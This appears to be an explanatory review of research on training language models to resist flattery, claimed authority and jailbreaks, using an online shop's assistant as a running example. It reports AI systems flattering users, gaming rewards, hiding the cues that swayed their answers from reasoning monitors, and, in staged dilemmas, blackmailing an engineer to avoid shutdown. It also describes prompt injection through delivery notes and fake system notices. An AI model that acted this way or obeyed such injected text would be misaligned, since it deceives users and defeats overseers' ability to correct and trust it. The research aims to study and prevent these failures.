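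In the tests with false claims, Gemini avoided a user's wrong suggestion 86.0% of the time before this training. The output version raised this to 89.2%, and the activation version left it about the same. DPO lowered it to 73.0%, even though the same kind of preference pair made this model's refusals more robust.

These jailbreaks include role-play, text added before or after the request, and harmful requests hidden in lists of harmless ones. Most are unlike the social cues that Meincke and colleagues studied. One published test prompt combines role-play with taunts about the model's pride, which is closer to social pressure, but Irpan and colleagues don't report results for each type of jailbreak. The fall to 2.9% is therefore weak evidence about flattery or claimed authority. Their test of wrong suggestions clearly uses social cues, but it involves no prohibited requests.

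### When the plain answer is also bad

Consistency training can remove the effect of a framing, but it can't make a model better than it is on plain requests. If the shop's assistant gives out addresses in 5 of 100 plain requests, a perfectly consistent version will also give them out in 5 of 100 flattering ones. Irpan and colleagues avoided this limit by keeping only examples where the model refused the plain request.

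Without such a filter, the training could even do harm. In the 2026 persuasion study by Meincke and colleagues, models seem to have complied more often with the plain question than with the same question inside a flattering message. Training them to treat both alike would then make them comply with flattering requests more often.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency methods on models they had trained to misbehave. They produced sycophantic models by training on math conversations in which the user was right and the model confirmed the answer. The resulting models also confirmed wrong answers. The output version of consistency training then raised sycophancy by 10.0 points on average, and the activation version raised it by 18.8.

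The result for the output version is less certain, since sycophancy fell in 7 of its 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 for the activation version. Both methods cut reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by about 50 points.

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on plain prompts, so the training targets contained sycophancy too. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base models but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned ones. A developer should therefore teach a model to refuse plain requests before training it to be consistent.

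Africa and Mani also tested compliance with harmful requests. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. Most of these runs used methods without plain and framed pairs, such as training on the response in which the model is most confident. The result is a good reason to test refusals again after paired training, though it doesn't show that paired training weakens them.

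### Using new responses during training

In the output version, the model copies responses recorded before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model write a new response to the framed prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the plain prompt and scores each token of that response:

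difference = log p(token | framed prompt, model in training) − log p(token | plain prompt, frozen copy)

Training reduces this difference. Suppose the shop's assistant begins its reply to a flattering request with "Of course" 40% of the time, while the frozen copy, which doesn't see the flattery, would do so 2% of the time. The difference in log probability is log(0.40 / 0.02), or about 3.0, so training makes that opening less likely. The model gets feedback on the mistakes it currently makes.

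Han and colleagues compared training on new responses with the output version on three models for each task. When users suggested wrong answers, the untrained models gave the suggested answer 15.4% of the time. The output version reduced this to 11.2%, and training on new responses reduced it to 8.1%.

For harmful requests, the researchers trained on 100 jailbreak prompts and then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. The attackers succeeded on about 12% and 4% of test requests against two Qwen3 models trained with the output version, and on 0% and 1% when the models were trained on new responses instead. The paper's abstract reports a weaker average defense for the output version than these results show, so the size of its disadvantage is uncertain.

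The third model, gpt-oss-20b, resisted the attacker about equally well after either kind of training, but the output version made it refuse many more harmless requests and cut its accuracy on three general ability tests to below 10%. Training on new responses preserved much more of its ability. Han and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO, so it isn't clear how much of this advantage preference pairs would also provide.

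### Transfer between kinds of pressure

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether training Gemma 3 27B against one kind of pressure carries over to another. One model had learned to resist wrong suggestions, another to resist jailbreaks, and a third to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its work.

| Training against | Effect of wrong suggestions (untrained = 1) | Attack success on harmful requests |
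|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% |
| Wrong suggestions | 0.04 | 47% |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% |
| Repeated rejection | 0.94 | 87% |

Training against wrong suggestions removed 96% of their effect but hardly changed compliance with harmful requests. This is fairly direct evidence that a developer can't fix harmful compliance by training only on factual questions, although it comes from one model.

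Jailbreak training more than halved the effect of wrong suggestions, which Gautam and colleagues count as positive transfer. This transfer is hard to interpret because the training did not reduce attack success on the jailbreak test itself, unlike in the experiments by Irpan and colleagues. The training methods also differed between models. The one trained on wrong suggestions learned to match internal states, while the other two learned to copy responses.

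The increase to 87% is the most worrying result. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay engaged under pressure, which helps with a frustrated user but is wrong when the user wants something harmful. A shop that trains its assistant to be patient with angry customers should check whether the assistant has also become easier to pressure into giving out an address.

### Cues that the model stops mentioning

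Developers can monitor a reasoning model's written reasoning, but the output version may make this monitoring less useful. The model wrote the recorded response without seeing the cue, so the response never mentions it. Training the model to copy that response teaches it not to mention the cue, even if the cue still affects its answer.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, proposed rewarding only the behavior that should stay the same. Their method samples many responses to each version of a prompt and measures how often the model yields. Each response to the framed prompt then earns

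reward = −(p_framed − p_plain) × (T − p_framed)

where the two p's are the yielding rates and T is 1 if this response yields and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model yields 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that yields earns −0.35 × 0.60, or −0.21, and one that doesn't earns −0.35 × −0.40, or +0.14. When the rates are equal, every reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on what the model writes about the cue.

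Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on questions with an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on very hard exam questions with six kinds of cue, five of which were not used in training. On those five, rate matching and the output version reduced Llama's switches to the wrong answer by about the same amount. Rate matching also reduced switches for gpt-oss-20b, but the output version brought that model no clear improvement on average.

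When adding the cue had switched the answer to the one the cue pointed to, the output version made both models much less likely to mention the cue. Rate matching mostly preserved how often they mentioned it, although gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less often than before. The researchers counted even indirect references as mentions, so a monitor that doesn't know which cue to look for would catch fewer.

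Rate matching used only 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for the output version. But it sampled 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in all, so it took much more computation per question. Imran and colleagues did not test harmful requests.

### Whether the added text should matter

All these methods assume that the added text is irrelevant. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, examined what models learn when that assumption is sometimes false. They trained two models with four methods on the same 1,213 questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, and about a fifth of the suggestions were right. One method, introduced by Gautam and colleagues, matches the model's attention patterns. The table shows how often a wrong suggestion changed a model's answer from the correct one to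 the suggested one.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B: trained cue | Gemma 2 2B: five new cues | Llama 3.1 8B: trained cue | Llama 3.1 8B: five new cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| Output version | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| Activation version | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| Attention version | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Rate matching | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

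Rate matching looks best, although part of its advantage in Gemma came from the model answering D about half the time. The output version made both models more likely to accept an argument for a wrong answer, which can't be seen in the averages for new cues. The rate rose from 73.7% to 82.3% in Gemma and from 50.9% to 74.3% in Llama. A model trained to ignore bare suggestions may therefore still be vulnerable to a user who argues, such as someone who claims to be a police officer and cites a law.

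Training reduced the influence of correct suggestions at least as much as that of wrong ones. The researchers took questions that the models answered wrongly on their own and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. After training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion far less often, and the average drops differed by no more than 7 points for any method.

Gupta and colleagues also tried changing the targets of the output version depending on whether the suggestion was right. This mostly weakened the training without making the models more selective. Yang and Yeung had more success with preference pairs, which they used to teach a model when to trust a source.

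The training cues all came before the question, and when the researchers put a cue at the very end of the prompt instead, the activation and attention versions removed less than a tenth of its effect. Varying the cue's position during training made the output version work better on cues at the end, but in Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the beginning. Developers should therefore test praise both before and after the request.

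For flattery, the assumption of irrelevance holds, so the plain refusal is a suitable target, even if it doesn't thank the user for the compliment. For claimed roles, the assumption often fails:

| Text added to the request | What the policy calls for | Suitable training |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the assistant | The same refusal | Copy the plain response |
| A claim to be a police officer | No address, but directions for filing a legal request | Match only the disclosure rate, or write a separate target |
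| A claim to be a shopkeeper who wants to prevent theft | Advice on what to look out for | Write a separate target |
| Confirmation from the shop's software that the user placed the order | The address | Write a separate target |

In the police officer's case, the assistant should withhold the address in both versions of the request, but training it to copy its refusal of the plain request would teach it to leave out the directions a real officer needs. Rate matching could count only whether the response contains the address, without constraining the rest of the wording. None of these studies tested this.

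The shopkeeper needs a different answer from an anonymous user, so any form of consistency training on that pair would teach the model to break the policy. Leaving such pairs out may not be enough, because learning to ignore praise could make the model give less weight to everything users say about themselves. Chua and colleagues saw a hint of this when accuracy on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after training. A developer who trains on flattery should also check that the model still helps the shopkeeper.

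## Training against written policies and separate harm scores

Consistency training copies a model's answer from one prompt to another, so someone still has to decide which answer is right. In ordinary RLHF, that depends on how much raters like a response overall, so a friendly response that discloses prohibited information can be rated above a curt refusal. Developers have tried to prevent this by scoring harm separately, having a model apply written rules, and training models to reason from the policy itself. These methods can reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal. But few studies report results for flattery or claimed authority, and written rules can also reward models for giving in to pressure.

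### Limiting harm while maximizing helpfulness

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, asks raters about helpfulness and harm separately. The helpfulness judgments train a reward model, r, and the harm judgments train a cost model, c. As Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues explain in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the aim is then to

maximize average r, subject to average c ≤ d

where d is the most harm the developer will accept. In practice, the algorithm maximizes the average of r − λ × (c − d). It adjusts λ, the price of harm, during training, raising it while the average cost exceeds the limit. This resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed for agreement with false beliefs, except that here a limit on harm determines the size of the penalty.

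Suppose the shop trains its assistant on 1,000 requests. Ninety plainly ask for another customer's address, ten use flattery to ask for one, and the rest are harmless. Disclosing an address has a harm score of 1, and any other response has a harm score of 0. The developer sets d at 0.01, which allows ten disclosures. On helpfulness, disclosing the address scores 2 points higher than refusing for a plain request and 4 points higher for a flattering one. The table shows what happens as the weight on the harm score rises, ignoring the penalty for drift.

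| Price of harm, λ | Disclosure's lead, plain request | Disclosure's lead, flattering request | Disclosures | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | +4 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 3 on harm, the assistant meets the limit by refusing every plain request and granting every flattering one. The limit controls the total amount of harm, but what raters like still determines which requests lead to it. A drift penalty would make the difference between plain and flattering requests less extreme. The developer could also set a separate limit for framed requests, but this works only if praise doesn't also lower the cost model's scores.

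Pandit and colleagues focus on a different weakness, which is that Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from comparisons. Even when both responses are harmless, it has to give one a higher cost. Five responses produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a harmless response into the unsafe range. The cost model also seems to react to keywords. In one example, a user wanted sensitive information from government databases, and the reply refused and called social engineering dangerous and unethical. The cost model scored this refusal 0.70, which counts as unsafe. A shop's assistant that mentioned stalking when explaining a refusal might be penalized similarly.

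CS-RLHF instead uses a classifier trained on labels of individual responses. The classifier gave the same refusal a score of 0.35, on the safe side, and agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. CS-RLHF also replaces the adjustable penalty with a fixed one that applies only when the average harm score exceeds the limit. On a set of prompts that included jailbreaks, human evaluators preferred its responses to those of other methods in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

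The researchers prove that a large enough penalty keeps the average harm score close to the limit. If rewards range from 0 to 10, a penalty weight of 1,000 keeps the excess to 0.01 or less. In practice they use a moderate weight, which gives a looser guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the average, so in the shop example the ten flattering disclosures, which use up the allowance exactly, incur no penalty.

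The labels in CS-RLHF ignore the user's stated intent. Any response that could help someone do harm is labeled unsafe, whoever asked for it. A user therefore can't change the label by falsely claiming to be a police officer, but a shopkeeper who honestly explains why they want to know about shoplifting can't change it either. Pandit and colleagues chose this rule deliberately and left responses that depend on intent for later work.

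### Having a model apply written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaced human judgments of harm with a model's judgments based on written principles. The model first criticized and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. A model then used the principles to choose the better of two responses, and these choices helped train a reward model. Human raters still judged helpfulness. The researchers found that the resulting assistant was harmless without being evasive, because it explained its objections instead of just declining.

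OpenAI's rule-based rewards method, which Mu and colleagues described in 2024, breaks a policy into small, checkable statements. For the shop, these might include "the response gives a customer's address" and "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates whether each statement is true, and the method adds a weighted sum of the results to the ordinary helpfulness reward. Mu and colleagues combined safety and the avoidance of over-refusal into one score. Their method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

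The weights matter for framed requests because the assistant is still rewarded for being helpful. Suppose disclosing an address scores 2 points more than refusing when the request is plain, and 4 points more when it includes flattery. A 3-point penalty for disclosure will stop the assistant from answering the plain request but not the flattering one. A developer should therefore set the penalty using the most tempting framing in the training data rather than the average request.

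The written rules have since become much longer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes in detail the values and behavior that the company wants from its models, and it plays a crucial role in their training. A long document can explain exceptions that a short rule omits, but it also gives the model more to interpret.

### When the criteria reward agreement

Replacing human raters with a model and a rubric doesn't remove the bias toward agreement if the rubric also favors agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an automated judge. They measured inappropriate agreement with users' claims, not compliance with harmful requests.

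Claude Opus wrote a rubric emphasizing each of 20 values, such as empathy or courtesy, and each rubric was paired with one that prioritized the opposite. The prompt for the emphasizing rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but some of them came close to requiring it. Under the supportiveness rubric, the judge was to reward responses that validate the user's views and penalize those that challenge them. The social harmony rubric favored avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The respect for expertise rubric rewarded deference to users' claims about their own field, which is close to an instruction to accept claimed authority.

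The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each rubric, plus one with a neutral judge. At each step, the model wrote eight responses to a prompt, and training favored those that the judge scored above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the rates of inappropriate agreement were:

| Rubric | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Value emphasized | 39.88% |
| Neutral judge | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed | 36.93% |

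The paired rubrics differed by 2.95 percentage points on average. The emphasized rubrics raised the rate about two points above neutral, and the suppressed rubrics lowered it by about one. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, so it might have kept growing with more training.

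But the researchers picked these values because they expected them to cause sycophancy. They started with 3,602 labels based on a study of the values that AI models express in real conversations. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each value was to make a model sycophantic if a judge gave it too much weight, and 2,072 passed. The researchers kept 200 of these, favoring values that were both risky and common. Claude then predicted how a judge who strongly prioritized each value would choose between a sycophantic response and an appropriate one in 20 scenarios. The researchers selected 20 values covering different themes from the 50 most strongly linked to sycophantic choices.

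The 2.95-point gap therefore shows that a well-meant value can make a model more agreeable, but not how much a typical rubric would. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly drawn values, the gap was positive for some, such as self-expression, and negative for others, such as clinical precision. The experiment also used one small model and one training algorithm, and it compared emphasizing a value with suppressing it, a stronger contrast than most developers would create by accident.

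The screening is somewhat reassuring about safety rubrics. Of the 200 values tested, safety had one of the weakest links to sycophancy. Claude predicted that a judge who prioritized safety would choose the sycophantic response in 11 of the 20 scenarios, about what one would expect from chance. The risk is greater when a developer scores safety and supportiveness together, because a customer service rubric could reward the same warmth that makes raters prefer a disclosure.

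### Authority from the channel

The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024, ranks instructions by the channel they arrive through, because a user can claim to be anyone but can't easily change the channel. Instructions from the developer rank above those from the user, and both rank above text in web pages, files and other outside material. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar system in which each instruction has an authority level and, when two conflict, the model follows the one with more authority.

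In the shop, the same words can have a different status depending on where they appear:

| Message | Channel | How the assistant should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's software states that the user placed this order | Developer | Rely on it |
| The user says they placed the order | User | An unverified claim |
| The user types a fake system notice saying the shop has verified them | User | An unverified claim |
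| A delivery note tells the assistant to give the address to anyone who asks | Outside material | Information about the note, not an instruction |

Wallace and colleagues trained models to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with those above them. When a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher one, the models learned to respond as if they had never seen the lower one, much like copying the answer to a plain prompt in consistency training. The trained models resisted kinds of attack that were missing from the training data, but they also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

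Current models follow the ranking reliably when the attack is direct. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays OpenAI's figures for a recent model, which scored 99.99% against direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% against indirect ones hidden in outside content. If these are shares of attacks resisted, about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with 287 in 10,000 indirect ones. The second figure matters more to a shop whose assistant reads delivery notes and customer emails. Neither figure measures resistance to flattery or to a claimed profession.

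The hierarchy also can't settle every framed request. It works well if the developer has written a rule against giving out addresses, because users can't overrule that rule with praise or a claimed rank. Without such a rule, the model may have no conflicting instructions to resolve. The shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting isn't trying to change a rule, so the model still has to decide whether to believe them.

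### What the published rules say about unverified claims

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that bear on how a model should treat claimed authority. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user message that claims to be from OpenAI should get no more authority than any other user message, since a genuine one would arrive through the system channel.

The October 2026 version keeps this ranking, so a user who claims to speak for OpenAI or the shop should still have only a user's authority. As Mowshowitz notes, the new version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk, alongside harmful instructions and failures that originate with the model. It also prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

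According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update also adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This could help the shopkeeper, whose earlier messages might be full of questions about stock and staffing. But a remembered claim, such as someone saying last week that they were a police officer, is no better verified than a new one.

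Claude's constitution puts more weight on who might be asking. Because Claude usually can't verify a user's identity, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can grant others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would help them do little damage. A user's stated reason can change which response is best, but Claude should be more careful with claims that would permit something it wouldn't do by default than with requests to be more cautious. It should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

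Suppose 1,000 people tell the shop's assistant that they are police officers and ask for an address, and 950 of them are telling the truth. Refusing does little harm to the real officers, who can file a legal request, but any of the other 50 might use the address to find someone who is hiding from them. The assistant should therefore refuse even though the claim is usually true. It can give general advice on spotting shoplifters even if many of the people who say they are shopkeepers are lying.

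The two approaches give the same answers in the shop, and neither gives any weight to praise, but they may fail differently. A detailed and sympathetic story could lead a model to overestimate how many senders are honest. A rule based on the channel doesn't depend on that estimate, but it is less useful when an honest user can't prove who they are. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules of action and Anthropic's as more focused on character. He also criticizes many of OpenAI's new examples for having obvious answers, which would make them a poor guide to borderline claims.

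### Whether models follow the rules

A published rule sets a target for training that models may not yet meet. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), reports OpenAI as saying that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec and that it is exploring new ways to teach them the principles.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how closely earlier models followed their developers' written policies. They wrote test prompts for more than 100 statements in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model from each company judged whether its own responses followed that company's rules. Anthropic's model followed them 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose prompts to draw out both compliant and non-compliant responses, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The rates also cover tone,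 political balance and other matters besides safety, and they don't separate out requests framed with flattery, claimed authority or social pressure.

The study also shows that a judge can apply a rule too literally. One OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked this as a violation, although CPR would have prevented the harm. Using those judgments as rewards would have trained the models to be less useful in an emergency.

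Testing a whole policy also leaves few prompts for each rule. OpenAI's public test set for the Model Spec has 596 prompts covering 225 points, an average of fewer than three per point. So few prompts may reveal a rule the model ignores, but they can't show whether compliance depends on how a user asks.

### Reasoning from the policy's text

In the methods so far, the written policy guides whoever or whatever scores the responses. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches the text to the model itself:

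1. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of the policy, and writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies before it answers.
2. A judge with access to the policy keeps the best examples.
3. The developer removes the policy from the prompt and uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model both the reasoning and the answer. The model now has to recall the rules for itself.
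4. In reinforcement learning, a judge with the policy scores the model's answers without seeing its reasoning.

Guan and colleagues reported that the method made models more resistant to jailbreaks and reduced over-refusal. This makes sense for claimed authority, because a model that has learned why the policy allows an exception can check whether the reason applies. But the persuasion experiments on finished models show that social cues can still influence a model that reasons before answering.

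One possible reason is that the reasoning has little effect on the answer. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), Kim and Kumar examined four open reasoning models on 1,000 harmful jailbreak prompts. The models rarely explored the harmful reading of a request in their reasoning, and when they did, their final answers tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that the reasoning often just confirms a decision the model has already made, which would also explain why models refuse harmless requests that look suspicious.

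They therefore trained a small model to consider the harmful reading and then return to a safe answer. On harmful prompts, the reward was

reward = min(harmfulness of reasoning, 0.3) + (1 − harmfulness of answer)

with both harmfulness scores between 0 and 1. The cap keeps the model from earning more and more by making its reasoning worse. Three invented responses show how the formula ranks them:

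| Response | Reasoning score | Answer score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Considers the harmful reading, then refuses | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.29 |
| Considers the harmful reading, then complies | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

On harmless prompts, the model earned a reward for being helpful instead, so it couldn't do well by refusing everything. When Kim and Kumar applied the combined reward to the whole response, the reasoning still became far more harmful than necessary, and answers to harmless prompts got worse. Training became stable when they rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, best balanced safety against over-refusal among open models of its size and type. It performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method and was more robust to attacks.

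A model reasoning this way about the supposed police officer could consider both that the claim is true and that it is a stalker's trick, then find a response that suits both cases. However, the tests used jailbreaks and ambiguous harmless requests, so they don't show whether SEAR works against praise or a claimed rank. Rewarding harmful reasoning also makes it harder for developers to monitor the model's reasoning, because alarming thoughts would no longer be a clear sign that the model is about to do something wrong.

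### Training on reasons

Rules can't cover every case, so developers want what models learn in training to carry over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using staged dilemmas in which an AI agent can pursue its goal through misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The tests measure what the agent chooses to do. They don't include framed requests or test whether the agent agrees with false claims.

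The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated responses with added instructions that led the assistant to explain its values, and removed those instructions before training. The best version cut the rate to about 3%.

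The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution. These conversations didn't resemble the tests at all, and the assistant in them has no goal of its own to protect and no tools to misuse.

| Training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
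| No added training | — | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behavior with reasons, similar dilemmas | 30 million | 3% |
| Good behavior with reasons, similar dilemmas | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting step | — | 19% |

The last two rows suggest that the gain depended on the quality of the advice. In the final step, Claude compared each conversation with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the advice barely helped. The experiment shows that examples of correct behavior aren't enough by themselves. It doesn't prove that the stated reasons caused the whole gain, because the rewriting could have improved responses in several ways at once.

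The researchers also tried selecting the good transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, instead of a judge looking for misconduct. This worked even worse than the approach that reached 15%. They believe the preference model was a poor measure of how an agent should act in these situations. A reward model that is reliable in ordinary chats may therefore be unreliable in new kinds of cases, including new kinds of social pressure.

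Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the improvement extended beyond the staged dilemmas. On an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehavior, the model trained on advice did better than those trained on the dilemmas themselves. Training on cases close to the test had reduced misbehavior on the test without a similar improvement on the audit. A developer who trains this way loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains.

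The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model Anthropic had released since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on the misconduct test. But Kutasov and colleagues say that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test, so their scores are weak evidence that they learned a general principle. In situations unlike its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. The zeros are stronger evidence for later models, which were not trained on such dilemmas.

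Documents about the constitution also helped, even though they contained no conversations to imitate. Training a model on a large set of these documents and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary harmful chat requests. The tools were useless for the requests, but including them made the training carry over better to agents. This matters for the shop's developer because an assistant that learned to refuse only in plain chats might refuse less reliably once it can look up orders.

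A similar experiment on social pressure would be fairly simple. In the training conversations, a shop worker could ask the assistant what to do about a charming caller who wants a customer's address, or about someone who says they are a police officer. The assistant would explain why charm is irrelevant, why the officer should file a request, and why a customer whose identity the shop has confirmed should get their own details. The researchers would then make framed requests to the assistant itself, using appeals that never appeared in the advice, and compare the results with those of a model trained only on refusals.

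## Evidence from deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company withdrew it within days and traced the behavior partly to a new reward based on users' ratings. The episode shows that rewarding user approval can contribute to flattery and validation, but the reported failure did not include compliance with prohibited requests.

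### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the more detailed of OpenAI's two accounts, explains that the company follows pretraining with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behavior.

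The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable responses, and OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

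Invented numbers show how changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose a model starts out agreeing inappropriately 30% of the time, and its existing reward scores such agreement one point below correction. Three changes each raise the score for agreement by 0.4 points. At strength 5, the formula from the parcel example gives these rates after training:

| Changes included | Reward gap | Inappropriate agreement |
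|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.3% |
| Any one | −0.6 | 2% |
| Any two | −0.2 | 14% |
| All three | +0.2 | 54% |

A developer who tested each change separately would see a rate of only 2%. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes a version trained without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear how much of the real shift came from those ratings.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

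### Why testing missed the problem

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no release test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

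The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this failure because its thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded. A model that wins approval through flattery will score well on both the test and the signal. To catch the flattery, a developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on the user's reaction, such as how often the model endorses claims known to be false.

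OpenAI then changed its review process. It said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking its release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users opt in to testing a model before launch.

Those changes make a bad update easier to catch. OpenAI also said it would improve the reward itself by giving more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could help when users eventually discover that a flattering answer misled them. It would do little for the online shop, because someone who has obtained another customer's address may stay satisfied.

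### User ratings and prohibited requests

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that these people reward agreement more than independent raters do. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this but does not test it. If the shop trained its assistant on ratings from the chat, the customer whose address the assistant disclosed could not rate the conversation, because they would never see it.

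Neither account reports that the model complied with more prohibited requests. OpenAI did say that the behavior could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky actions. But the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI does not report that the update failed any of them. The update may have made the model more agreeable in other ways without weakening its refusals. That would be plausible for a model with separate rewards for safety, but neither account includes compliance rates to confirm it.

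### Developers' test results in 2026

Developers have since published results more directly relevant to framed requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of users who try to override the model's instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers claims of authorization that the model can't verify. Anthropic also measured sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, gives figures for Claude Mythos Preview. The tests differ too much for the table to rank the models.

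| Model | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Resistance to users who try to override higher-ranking instructions | 99.99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Resistance to malicious instructions in outside material | 99.79%, up from 96.23% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Acceptance of unverifiable claims of authorization | Somewhat more ready to accept them than Opus 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Responses to single harmful requests | Undesirable somewhat more often than in recent Claude models |
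| Claude Sonnet 5 | Sycophancy | Markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Honesty under pressure | 95.4%, level with the best earlier Claude models |
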